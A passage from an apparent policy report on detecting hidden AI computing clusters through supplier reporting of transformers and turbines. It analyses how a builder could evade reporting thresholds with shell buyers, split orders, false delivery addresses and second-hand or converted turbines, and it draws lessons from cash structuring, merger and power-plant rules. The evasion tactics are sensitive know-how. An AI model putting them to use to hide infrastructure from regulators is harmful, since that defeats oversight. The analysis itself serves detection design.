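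A redacted *Slot Reservation Agreement* filed with a Canadian regulator shows what a maker can demand. The buyer must make a payment within two business days, which it loses if the agreement ends without a sale. Within ten business days, it must also provide an irrevocable letter of credit from a bank the seller finds reasonably acceptable. The letter commits the bank to pay the cancellation fee if the buyer does not. A new company with no income would struggle to obtain one without a richer backer, and the bank would know who the backer was.

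Reserved production slots also create a reporting gap. Reuters quotes Michael Novev of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, who says developers sometimes buy production slots for transformers without a specific project. A report filed at that point would have no delivery address, so the supplier would have to update it once the buyer chose a site. If buyers can transfer their slots, the supplier would also have to report any transfer.

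### What shell buyers add, and what still links them

A shell buyer is a company with little business of its own that buys on behalf of someone it does not name. Under a yearly limit per buyer, each shell buyer has its own allowance. Four are enough for the reference case in the worked example, and ten could buy up to 475 MVA. They are not needed to avoid the per-order rule, which a single buyer can already avoid. They help avoid the per-site rule only if false or intermediate addresses hide where the equipment ends up.

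Openly declared projects can be secretive too, so secrecy about a buyer is not enough to identify a hidden cluster. For example, an *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026) covers power for a data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, but the public copy on file with the state's utility regulator omits the names of both the buyer and the seller. A supplier that treated every unfamiliar company as suspect would report many ordinary developers.

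One way to link shell buyers is through their funding. Each can have its own bank account, but the money, or the collateral for a letter of credit, comes from the same source. A supplier sees only the last payment in the chain. To trace the money further, the authority would need bank records, which supplier reporting does not cover.

All the equipment also has to arrive at the same place. Siemens Energy's *Terms and Conditions for Purchase of Goods and Services* (2019), which apply when the company is the buyer, require each purchase order for goods to state the address of the final destination. The supplier has its own reason to care about the address because it bears the risk of loss until the goods arrive. A shell buyer can give a warehouse address and arrange the last journey itself, but then a haulier has a record of the destination. Unit transformers weigh only a few tonnes and travel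 on ordinary lorries, but large power transformers commonly weigh more than 100 tonnes and need special vehicles and road permits. Public authorities may therefore have a record of a large transformer's final journey, regardless of what is on the invoice.

Matching specifications can connect purchases that have different buyers and addresses. If four new companies each order 16 transformers with the same voltages, impedance and accessories within a few months, the most likely explanation is that one engineering team wrote the specification. The match is weaker evidence if the transformers are a common catalogue model rather than a custom design. If each order went to a different supplier, no supplier would notice the match, so the authority could find it only if the reports included technical details.

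Staff who install and commission equipment may be the hardest link between supplier and site to remove. In a proposal for a high-voltage circuit breaker, Siemens offers a field representative to oversee the customer's crew as they fill the breaker with insulating gas and to supervise or perform the commissioning tests. The normal fee is $2,000 a day plus $2,000 per round trip, so the visit leaves invoices and travel records. Siemens' *Standard Service Terms and Conditions* tie the work to a site identified in the contract. The buyer can't use a warehouse address for this, because the technician has to go where the breaker is.

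Using a different maker for each shell buyer does not prevent this. A technician sent to work on one maker's 16 transformers would see 48 others nearby with competitors' nameplates. The technician might not find this unusual, but would have seen more of the project than any of the four makers' sales departments.

A builder could use its own engineers instead. That is fairly easy for unit transformers and much harder for turbines, whose owners usually depend on the maker for parts and repairs. Some contracts rule it out, such as Siemens Energy's *General Terms and Conditions for Service* (2021), which require the customer to have all work on the system done by Siemens Energy or by firms it has authorised. Makers may also receive sensor readings that can show when a plant is running. GE Vernova, for example, supplied a power station in Senegal with cloud software that uses such readings to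 detect faults. A hidden builder would decline such a service and accept a greater risk of breakdowns.

### More sales mean more chances of a report

Each additional sale also gives someone else a chance to become suspicious. Suppose sellers can report a suspicious sale of any size, and each sale has an independent chance p of being reported. The chance of at least one report after n sales is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an invented p of 2%.

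| Sales | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 22 | 36% | 7% |
| 60 | 70% | 34% |

A cluster could plausibly involve sixty sales, since it also needs switchgear, switchboards and hundreds of cooling units. The chance of two reports matters because an overworked authority might ignore a single vague report but would find it harder to dismiss two that pointed to the same address.

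Even so, the builder gains from splitting. Under the per-order rule, one order for 64 transformers would certainly lead to a report, while 22 small orders would have a 36% chance of leading to at least one. Raising that chance to 90% would require about a 10% chance of a suspicion report on each sale, or about 44% if the builder used four shell buyers with one order each. Splitting therefore adds the most risk of a suspicion report under rules that force a builder to make many purchases. A few bigger orders from unknown companies might each attract more attention, but nobody has measured how much more.

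The table probably overstates the authority's chances because it assumes that each order is judged independently. A salesperson who accepts the customer's story the first time will usually go on accepting it, so 22 orders placed with one salesperson are closer to one judgement than to 22. Different suppliers will also hear the same story, and a convincing one will satisfy most of them.

Suppose half of all hidden builders have a convincing story and a 0.2% chance of being reported at each sale, while the other half have a 3.8% chance, so the average is still 2%. After 60 sales, the chance of at least one report is about 11% for the convincing builders and 90% for the rest. The overall chance is 51%, compared with 70% if every builder faced the average 2% chance per sale. Supplier reporting is therefore least likely to find the builders who prepare best, who may also be the most worrying.

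Dependence can also work against the builder. A supplier that discovers that one shell buyer's story is false may recheck similar customers. If it files a report, the authority can ask other suppliers about the same address or specification, which makes the remaining purchases riskier. This works only if the authority follows up before the last deliveries arrive.

Ordinary buying habits also give sellers a reason not to report orders. The Next Web reports that some utilities reserve factory slots before anyone has approved a project, and that analysts suspect buyers of booking capacity with several suppliers at once. Growth in demand also makes any one order less conspicuous. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that US buyers ordered 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the past 20 years.

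If sellers had no duty to report suspicion, there would be little basis for assuming a 2% chance of a report per sale. A seller that doubted a buyer could refuse the order, and in a shortage it would lose little because another customer would take the slot. But the authority would learn nothing from a refusal, and the builder could try the next supplier. Telling the authority voluntarily might breach a confidentiality clause and would bring the seller no benefit. If the chance of a report fell to 0.1% per sale, the chance of at least one report from 60 sales would be only 6%. The invoices, test reports and travel records would still exist, but investigators would need a company name or a site from some other source to know whose files to request.

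## What happened when other rules set reporting thresholds?

No supplier reporting duty is known to be in force, so evidence on how buyers and sellers would respond to one has to come from thresholds in other fields. Governments have set thresholds for cash deposits, mergers, public contracts and small power plants, and in each field some people have deliberately stayed below them.

Much of this was legal. If a rule treats small projects differently, a company is allowed to choose a smaller project for that reason, and often does so openly. Concealment means hiding a fact the rule depends on, such as who is buying the equipment or where it will go.

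### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

Banks, casinos and other financial institutions in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Treasury introduced this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN for leaving the threshold unchanged. FinCEN's director said the following month that the Treasury might take steps to raise it, as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

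Dividing a large sum into smaller transactions to avoid a report is called structuring. It became a separate crime in 1986, 14 years after the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions was introduced. In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule. An institution must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, even if they took place at different branches. In 1992 Congress also let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions, which now cover deposits that seem designed to stay just under the limit.

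Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, structuring a transaction is a crime only if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The section also makes it a crime to cause an institution to file a report with a material omission or false statement.

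The same prohibition covers ordinary businesses, which must report cash payments of more than $10,000. They filed 420,400 of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). So supplier reporting would not be the first American rule to make sellers of goods report on their customers.

Structuring is still common. Institutions filed more than 500,000 suspicion reports about it in 2023, roughly one in nine of all such reports. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who dislike giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. This evidence shows that people split transactions and that institutions can notice, but not how often they notice, because nobody has a count of the cases they missed. A suspicion report also doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong.

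Cash reports are rarely read. Institutions filed about 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Suspicion reports start far more investigations. In the 2025 fiscal year, institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicion reports. Of the criminal investigations that the US tax service opened because of a filing, 89.3% began with a suspicion report and 9.2% with a cash report. A suspicion report was therefore about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start one of these investigations.

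That comparison covers only one agency and includes suspicion reports of every kind, so it is weak evidence about structuring in particular. It also understates the value of cash reports. The main subject appeared in at least one cash report in two-thirds of all investigations the tax service opened that year, though FinCEN does not say how much the reports helped. Nearly all the agencies GAO surveyed considered these reports important, and an estimated 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Reports of large equipment orders might similarly add detail to an investigation that began with a tip.

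Adding transactions together has been harder than the rule suggests. One large bank told GAO that it recorded who made each transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones took the total past $10,000. Three other large banks read the rule as requiring nothing below $10,000. The combined reports can also be hard to use. One bank had seen some with more than 750 parties, and federal investigators said that large combined reports could mix unrelated people and obscure the money trail.

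### When investigators relied on the pattern

The US tax service's criminal investigators enforced the structuring law partly by seizing money. An inspector general, TIGTA, examined this practice in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The money came from a legal source in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where its source could be determined. Most of the people affected ran businesses such as restaurants, jewellery stores and gas stations.

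Structuring is a crime even when the money is legal, so a legal source does not prove that the owners were innocent. The more basic problem, according to the audit, was that investigators generally justified seizures by the pattern of transactions without first asking the owners about it. In 54 cases, owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping transactions below $10,000, and in most of these the auditors found no evidence that anyone had checked the explanations. Investigators focused on legal businesses partly because the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than cases against drug traffickers or money launderers.

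The tax service changed its policy in October 2014 and said it would pursue structuring cases involving legal money only in exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to apply for the return of their money. FinCEN has also clarified that a bank does not have to report structuring unless it has information that the customer designed the transactions to evade a report, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

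An order for several transformers just below a reporting threshold would raise the same difficulty. Its size would justify questions, but a factory or developer might have chosen it for an ordinary reason. Investigators would need further evidence, such as an email about the threshold or a false delivery address.

### Mergers that no longer had to be reported

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger in the United States to notify the antitrust authorities in advance if the deal is large enough. In 2001, the minimum rose from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted many smaller deals. Those deals were still illegal if they harmed competition, but companies no longer had to report them.

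The sudden change made it possible to measure the effect of reporting. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change among newly exempt deals with the change among deals the reform did not affect. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

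Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that an increase in mergers between competitors did not by itself show harm to competition. Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers this objection for one industry. It covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only around half of them. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two antitrust authorities, prevented about 300.

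The commission made buyers give up clinics in nearly 90% of the reportable deals that would have left patients with the least choice. It almost never did so in exempt deals, even when one company ended up owning every clinic in the area. With other factors held equal, exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%.

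This is the strongest evidence from the four fields because it covers the deals that the authorities missed as well as those they saw. It also shows how much can go unreported without any concealment. The law exempted purchases of small clinics, so buyers did not have to disguise or split them. A supplier-reporting threshold could likewise leave smaller clusters unreported by suppliers, even if a treaty still required the owners to declare them.

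*Stealth Consolidation* does not show that companies shrank deals to fit under the limit, and *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* suggests that the response was more complicated. The second study compares industries that the 2001 change affected more with those it affected less over the following two decades. It associates the reform with a shift in recorded acquisitions towards larger deals, deals within one industry, and repeat buyers. One would not expect a shift towards larger deals if companies had mainly shrunk their purchases. But the study counts recorded deals, and fewer of the small ones may have entered the records once companies no longer had to report them.

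In real terms, the merger threshold has risen while the cash threshold has fallen. The authorities raise the merger threshold regularly, and it now stands at about $134 million, with much higher limits for many deals. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the vast majority of mergers no longer undergo antitrust review. Inflation has meanwhile filled FinCEN's database with cash transactions of ever smaller real value. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports by 65% in the 2023 fiscal year. An MVA threshold would drift like the merger threshold, with more computing power falling below it as chips improve.

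### Public contracts just below a limit

Public procurement data can show signs of manipulation even when nobody is caught doing it. If officials ignored a limit when they priced contracts, about as many contracts would fall just below it as just above. An excess just below the limit, which economists call bunching, suggests that somebody adjusted the values.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, applied this test to a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which contractors could compete for contracts below new limits. They found bunching just under the limits in construction and services and, to a lesser degree, in goods. Goods may be harder to manipulate because many have a standard price, while the scope of a building project is easier to adjust. Transformers resemble goods in this respect. A rule based on their rating would leave even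 less room for adjustment than one based on price, because the factory test checks the rating.

Officials can keep a contract under a limit by making it smaller or by splitting it. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, a draft paper on Colombia by Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), finds substantial manipulation and evidence of both methods. The distinction matters for AI clusters because a builder who splits the equipment orders for a 12 MW cluster still gets all 12 MW. Cutting the planned cluster to 9 MW also avoids a report, but the builder ends up with less computing, so the threshold has still limited the cluster.

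Bunching, an unusually large number of orders just below the threshold, would be harder to detect in transformer sales than in public contracts. Researchers had data on contracts both above and below the limit, but under a supplier-reporting threshold the authority would see only the sales above it. It would first have to obtain records of smaller sales, perhaps by sampling suppliers' books. Even then, bunching would show that some buyers were adjusting their orders, but not which ones.

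### Power plants a mile apart

The closest case to a per-site threshold for AI clusters is a rule for small power plants. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) generally requires American utilities to buy power from small renewable plants of up to 80 MW. To stop developers from dividing a large plant into several small ones, the law counts equipment at one site together if it has the same or affiliated owners and the same energy source. Congress left the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to decide what counts as one site.

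For years, FERC counted projects more than a mile apart as separate plants. Landowners and power buyers wanted to be able to argue that some of these projects were really one plant, but FERC refused, according to *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor*, a note from the law firm Stoel Rives. Developers could therefore be sure their projects would be counted separately if they kept them more than a mile apart.

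Even this simple rule left room for argument about where to measure from. In February 2017, Beaver Creek applied for PURPA status for two wind projects in Montana, each with 32 turbines and a capacity of about 80 MW. They were next to two more 80 MW projects, which brought the total to about 320 MW. Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Questions Wind Farms on Calculation of PURPA’s One-Mile Rule* reports that Beaver Creek said its two projects had no common ownership with each other or with their neighbours, but acknowledged that if FERC disagreed, the projects' closeness raised the question of how it would measure the distance.

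Beaver Creek proposed measuring from the centre of each project. By that method the projects were more than a mile apart, although some turbines near the boundaries were within a mile of turbines in another project. According to Greentech Media's *How Calculating FERC’s 1-Mile Rule Could Affect Renewable Energy Projects*, the applicants told FERC this themselves and asked it to waive the rule if it rejected their method. FERC therefore had the locations it needed to judge their argument about how the rule applied.

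FERC changed the rule in July 2020 with Order 872, *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020). The table shows how the order treats projects that have affiliated owners and use the same energy source.

| Distance between projects | Earlier rule | Order 872 |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | One site | One site |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Separate sites | Presumed separate, but open to challenge |
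| Ten miles or more | Separate sites | Separate sites |

Project Finance's *PURPA overhauled* explains that a utility can challenge the presumption in the middle range by showing that the projects share characteristics. The regulation, in a copy on file with the Missouri Public Service Commission, applies this to projects that file on or after 31 December 2020. The new rule makes it harder to divide a plant between neighbouring plots, but it also removes the certainty that a fixed cutoff gave developers.

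Opponents challenged the order in court. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petitioners Opening Brief* argues that FERC designed the ten-mile rule to disqualify more plants rather than to define a site. Any authority that chose a distance for AI clusters would have to justify it. Electrical equipment on neighbouring plots may well serve one cluster, but fibre can connect chips at sites much more than ten miles apart.

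The PURPA evidence is weaker than the merger evidence in one important way. It includes no estimate of how many developers split a plant they would otherwise have built as one, only individual disputes and FERC's decision to change the rule.

### Export rules for AI chips

AI hardware has had its own size limits, but they have produced little evidence about how buyers behave. At the end of the Biden administration, the United States adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power could go to many countries. In May 2025 the next administration said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the rule was still on the books but unenforced in February 2026. Buyers therefore had little reason to keep their orders below its limits.

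The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published guidance advising chip sellers to check whether a data center has the infrastructure to run more than 10 MW of servers with advanced chips, and to look more closely at sites of 10 MW or above. A 10 MW site can run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The guidance does not require sellers to report every such site, and no study has yet examined whether data centers cluster just below 10 MW.

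The bureau also lists warning signs that apply at any size. They include an unknown installation address, a customer who won't say where its parent company is based, and a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the chips. Supplier reporting would use transformers to find a cluster, while the last sign treats missing transformers as evidence that the chips may be going somewhere else. A hidden builder buying from a careful chip seller would have to show that seller some of the equipment it was trying to keep out of the authority's records, but could avoid this check by using smuggled chips.

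Some export controls also depend on what the seller knows. The legal definition of knowledge includes having reason to know something and being aware of a high probability that it is true. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay a $140 million penalty for violations based on this wider definition, the first corporate penalty of its kind, according to Morgan Lewis. The exporter also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. Splitting an order offers less protection against such a rule, because a seller who sees warning signs has to look into them however small the sale is. A signed statement from the customer may not be enough to resolve them.

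### What carries over to transformers and turbines

Cash is interchangeable and anonymous, so once someone has spent it, investigators may have only paperwork to follow. A transformer is heavy, has a serial number and stays in one place for years. Inspectors who find a suspected site can read the nameplates, ask the manufacturer of each unit who bought it and work out how the builder split the purchase, even long after the last delivery.

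Cash transactions are easier to add up than equipment purchases, however. A bank must total one customer's transactions over a single day, usually with software that covers all its branches, while a cluster's equipment may come from dozens of sellers over several years. If large banks disagree about how to apply the one-day rule, transformer distributors will probably find a rule covering several years even harder. FERC's approach avoids part of this problem because anyone with a map can check a distance. But it works only because developers tell FERC where their plants are in order to claim a benefit, and a builder hiding a cluster has no such reason to report its location honestly.

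Lawful sizing below the threshold would be common under supplier reporting, and much of it would have nothing to do with AI. A builder might choose three 63 MVA transformers over two of 126 MVA partly to save on spare capacity and partly to stay below a 100 MVA threshold. That would break no rule unless the law had its own version of the structuring offence. Prosecutors would then have to prove the builder's purpose, even though the choice also had a sound engineering reason. A false delivery address or a false statement about who will own the equipment is much better evidence, because neither has an engineering purpose.

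The threat of punishment would also affect a hidden builder differently from the companies in the merger studies. Those companies wanted to do legal deals, and many seem to have avoided mergers they expected the authorities to block. A hidden builder has already decided to break a more serious rule, so a reporting duty is more likely to change how it buys equipment than to make it give up. A prison sentence for structuring might still deter a supplier's staff or the directors of a shell buyer, but it would do little to deter officials acting for a state that wants the cluster built.

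An authority would also struggle to tell how well its threshold was working. Wollmann could measure what the antitrust authorities missed because his data on clinic ownership included deals that nobody had reported to them. There is no comparable list of hidden clusters. If supplier reports revealed none, the authority could not tell from the reports alone whether none existed or builders had learned to stay below the threshold.

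## Can used turbines and converted jet engines replace new ones?

If makers had to report every new turbine, someone secretly building an AI cluster could look for a used one sold years ago. Many ordinary developers already look for used turbines because new ones take so long to arrive. Aurora Tenorio of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Reuters in November 2026 that delivery in the United States takes six years on average. Worldwide orders exceed 100 GW, while factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year. The investment bank Jefferies expects capacity to reach about 87 GW in 2028 and demand to be 129 GW, so the secondary market will probably stay busy for years.

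According to Reuters, new turbines cost about $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, well-maintained used ones $1.5 million to $1.7 million, and refurbished units about $1.3 million. No reliable estimate exists of how much the secondary market adds to a global turbine supply worth about $25 billion a year. Noor Qureshi of the research firm Enverus told Reuters that there is too little spare equipment to offset a meaningful share of the delays.

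But Qureshi was talking about the whole industry, and a hidden builder needs far less. The 100 MW reference case has a site load of 120 MW, which three 50 MW turbines and a spare would cover. Those four turbines total 200 MW, about 0.2% of a year's worldwide orders. In May 2026 the Indiana power company Hallador Energy bought 460 MW of second-hand equipment in a single deal. A 1 GW cluster, with a site load of 1,200 MW, would need about three deals of that size, which would be much harder to find and to keep secret.

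The age of the American fleet also limits the choice. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) reports US orders of 66 GW in 2000, followed by no more than 11 GW a year through 2023. So many of the used turbines for sale in the United States are probably about 25 years old, and a buyer who wants a newer one may have to look abroad.

### Where second-hand turbines come from

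Some used turbines come from power stations that have closed or are about to. A crew dismantles the turbine and generator and moves them to a new site. Grid operators and energy ministries commonly list the generating units in their area, so an authority can often see when a unit retired and ask its last owner where it went.

A mothballed unit, which its owner has shut down but kept, may not have to move, because a buyer can take over the whole site. The hosting company Atlantic.Net got its jet-engine turbines by acquiring a facility that already had them, according to Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* (2026). The facility has three turbines and can run on any two. Supplier reporting would miss a purchase like this because nobody sells the turbines separately. The authority would have to find it in property or company records.

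Other turbines have never run. Hallador Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes its contract to buy three turbines from Energy World Corporation. Energy World ordered two Siemens gas turbines in 2012 and a steam turbine in 2014 for a power station at Pagbilao in the Philippines. Workers assembled parts of the gas turbines, but nobody ever fired them. Hallador agreed to pay $350 million for the three machines, the gas turbines' generators and related equipment.

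A developer whose project fails may also want to sell its production slot to someone who would otherwise join the back of the queue. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Hallador Energy Bypasses OEM Backlog, Secures Unfired Siemens Turbine* (2026) describes non-refundable deposits of several million dollars as standard, which gives such a developer a strong reason to find a buyer. There is little public evidence of how often these sales happen.

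A reserved production slot is less useful than a finished turbine for staying out of reports, because the turbine does not exist yet and the maker still has to agree a specification, test the machine and deliver it. But if the slot belongs to a company set up for the project and someone buys that company, the maker's customer keeps the same name while its beneficial owner changes. A report filed when the developer reserved the slot would then name the wrong owner unless the rule required an update.

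The last source is retired airliners. An engine's core has a compressor, a combustor and the turbine that drives the compressor. In flight, most of the engine's useful power goes into thrust. To generate electricity instead, a conversion firm adds a generator, turbine stages to drive it, and new mountings and controls. Data Center Frontier reports that the Missouri firm ProEnergy has offered converted cores from the CF6-80C2, an engine used on wide-body airliners, in packages of roughly 50 MW.

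ProEnergy is also supplying the 13 turbines that Crusoe ordered in April 2026. PROENERGY (2026) calls the model the PE6000 and says the company will test-fit every unit at its factory before delivery. ProEnergy expects to deliver all 650 MW by summer 2027, little more than a year after announcing the order. The deal is good evidence of how quickly such turbines can arrive, but weaker evidence about the supply of old engines, because the company did not disclose whether the cores for this order came from retired aircraft.

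New small turbines can sometimes arrive nearly as quickly. Baker Hughes has an order for ten 28.3 MW turbines for data center projects in Georgia and Texas, with the first deliveries due in 2027, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes' Attention on Data Centers*. The six-year average therefore overstates the wait for a builder who can use small turbines. But waits vary widely, and a broker told Reuters that a new pair of 14.5 MW turbines would take five years.

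### Getting an old turbine to run

The parts of a turbine that touch hot gas wear with running hours and with each start, so a buyer needs the operating log to judge how much life is left. Tenorio warned that overhauled turbines can have unclear maintenance histories, little remaining life and weak long-term servicing. Hallador's turbines have no wear from running but have spent years in storage. Hallador plans to send the turbines to a Siemens factory in Charlotte and the generators to one in Memphis, where Siemens will take apart, inspect and restore them in an estimated 13 weeks.

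The contract shows how uncertain the cost of restoration was, even for unused turbines with the original maker's help. Hallador covers the first $22 million and half of the next $22 million. Energy World covers the other half and everything above $44 million, until its share reaches $315 million, or 90% of the purchase price. Hallador cannot reject the turbines, whatever Siemens finds. A builder who did not want to involve the maker would have to find another qualified firm to do the work or accept much more risk.

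A cluster that runs around the clock also wears out its turbines quickly. Atlantic.Net's Pete Cannata told Data Center Frontier that turbines need an inspection every 8,000 to 10,000 operating hours and regular maintenance every 25,000. Three turbines running all year would log about 26,300 hours between them, so by his figures the reference case would need about three inspections and one larger service a year, though intervals differ between models. One repair job took ProEnergy's workshop 65 days, so a builder without a spare turbine could lose much of its computing power for two months.

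Tenorio also questioned whether converted engines are suited to continuous work. The basic design has a long record in power generation, since GE Vernova's LM6000 turbine derives from the same CF6-80C2 engine. The condition of a particular core after years of flying is harder to judge.

The turbine also has to match the site's electrical frequency. A generator with two magnetic poles must turn at 3,600 revolutions a minute to produce 60 Hz, as in the United States, and at 3,000 to produce 50 Hz, as in Europe. Large turbines usually drive the generator directly, so their blades suit only one of these speeds. Hallador's machines were a good match because the Philippines also uses 60 Hz. Smaller turbines often have a gearbox between the turbine and the generator, which makes conversion easier.

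A site that is not connected to the grid can run at 50 or 60 Hz, so an authority should not assume that a 50 Hz turbine is useless in a 60 Hz country. But the rest of the site's equipment would have to match. A 60 Hz transformer running at 50 Hz needs about 17% less voltage to keep its iron core from saturating, and ordinary pump and fan motors turn about 17% slower. A builder would probably buy 50 Hz cooling equipment instead, which would be an unusual order for an American supplier.

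Gas supply limits how much power a site can generate, even if its turbines are cheap. At an illustrative efficiency of 40%, a 120 MW load burns about 700,000 cubic metres of gas a day. The site needs a pipeline with enough capacity and pressure, and the burners must suit the gas it delivers. Data Center Frontier notes that most sites also keep liquid fuel as a backup, which requires tanks and deliveries.

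Old control systems are another common problem, since the maker may no longer support them. Hallador's purchase excludes the plant's main control system, so Hallador has to get one elsewhere. At a data center with no grid connection to absorb changes in computing load, the controls must also keep the frequency steady. Batteries have to cover the short interruptions that turbines are too slow to handle.

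A buyer may also need emissions equipment that the original owner never installed. Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia or urea to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst. The 29 new aeroderivative packages that GE Vernova (2025) agreed to supply to Crusoe include this equipment, but a buyer of old turbines would have to order it separately and then get regular deliveries of ammonia or urea.

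The supply of replacement parts may be the tightest constraint. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026) identifies parts for the hot section, especially blades cast as single crystals of metal, as the industry's main bottleneck. Only a handful of suppliers can make them at scale. An old turbine needs the same kinds of parts as a new one, so its owner competes for the same factories' output. Those suppliers could be a useful source of reports, because even a turbine that dropped out of its maker's records decades ago will still need blades.

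All this work reduces the time saved. Hallador signed its contract on 30 May 2026 and now aims to start the plant in the second half of 2028, so turning existing turbines into a working power station would take about two to two and a half years. According to Hallador Energy's *Hallador Secures Up to $675 Million Debt Financing for Turtle Creek Gas* (2026), that schedule could still slip, because the turbines have yet to be loaded, cleared for export and refurbished.

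### What the quoted prices include

Wood Mackenzie expects new turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. Reuters gives a price of $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, which is roughly four times as much. Wood Mackenzie estimates that turbines make up 20–30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat from its gas turbines to run a steam turbine. A turbine cost of $600 would be 24–30% of the Reuters price, which suggests that Reuters is giving the cost of a complete plant. Reuters attributes its range to Aurora Energy Research but doesn't list what it includes.

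Small turbines cost more per kilowatt, but size alone doesn't explain the gap. Dan Poole of ReflowX, a broker, told Reuters that two 14.5 MW turbines would cost about $35 million new, or $1,200 per kilowatt. Boom Supersonic (2025), an aircraft company developing a 42 MW turbine, announced orders worth more than $1.25 billion along with a 1.21 GW order from Crusoe. If Crusoe's order accounts for nearly all of that sum, the price is about $1,030 per kilowatt.

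Hallador's deal is the best check because its costs are public at three stages. The equipment costs $760 per kilowatt. Transport, refurbishment, insurance and logistics add about $100 million, bringing the total to $980 per kilowatt. Pulse 2.0's *Hallador Locks In $2.4 Billion Of Segment Revenue Through 2040* reports that the company expects the finished plant to cost less than $800 million, or about $1,700 per kilowatt. The finished plant would therefore cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as the equipment alone. The table puts all these prices in the same unit.

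| Equipment | Dollars per kilowatt | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Two small used turbines (ReflowX) | 430 | The turbines |
| New turbine, forecast for end of 2027 (Wood Mackenzie) | 600 | The turbine |
| Never-fired turbines (Hallador) | 760 | Gas turbines, generators, steam turbine and spares |
| The same, delivered and restored | 980 | Adds transport, refurbishment and insurance |
| New 42 MW turbines (Boom) | About 1,030 | Calculated from the value of orders |
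| Two small new turbines (ReflowX) | 1,200 | The turbines |
| Refurbished units (Reuters) | 1,300 | Not stated |
| Used units (Reuters) | 1,500–1,700 | Not stated |
| Hallador's finished plant | 1,700 | Complete simple-cycle plant |
| New units (Reuters) | 2,000–2,500 | Not stated, but consistent with a complete combined-cycle plant |

Reuters' price for used units is higher than ReflowX's price for new turbines. It comes from Zach Machuca of Origin Partners, which buys power equipment for data center developers. His figure may include more equipment, or his customers may pay extra for immediate availability. The apparent discount of 15–40% isn't reliable because the used and new prices behind it come from different firms. The ReflowX comparison is more trustworthy because one broker priced the same model new and used. The used pair sold for $12.5 million, 64% less than new, but one sale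 of two small turbines is weak evidence for the price of large ones.

The spread of prices is a good reason to set a reporting threshold in megawatts rather than dollars. A hypothetical threshold of $20 million per order would catch the new pair of 14.5 MW turbines but miss the used pair, although either pair could power the same cluster.

### Who would know about the sale

If only original makers had to report turbine sales, Hallador's purchase would go unreported. Siemens sold the turbines in 2012 and 2014, and Energy World sold them to Hallador in 2026. Even if Siemens had reported its sales, the authority's record would have been of turbines for a power station in the Philippines.

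Siemens nevertheless knew about the resale. It gave Energy World a restoration estimate before the contract was signed, and it had to confirm that Energy World had settled an outstanding debt on the steam turbine. Its staff then helped dismantle the turbines at Pagbilao. The original supply contracts also required Energy World to obtain any buyer's written assurances protecting Siemens against liability. If the reporting duty covered inspections, restoration and major parts as well as sales, Siemens could have reported the new owner and the serial numbers.

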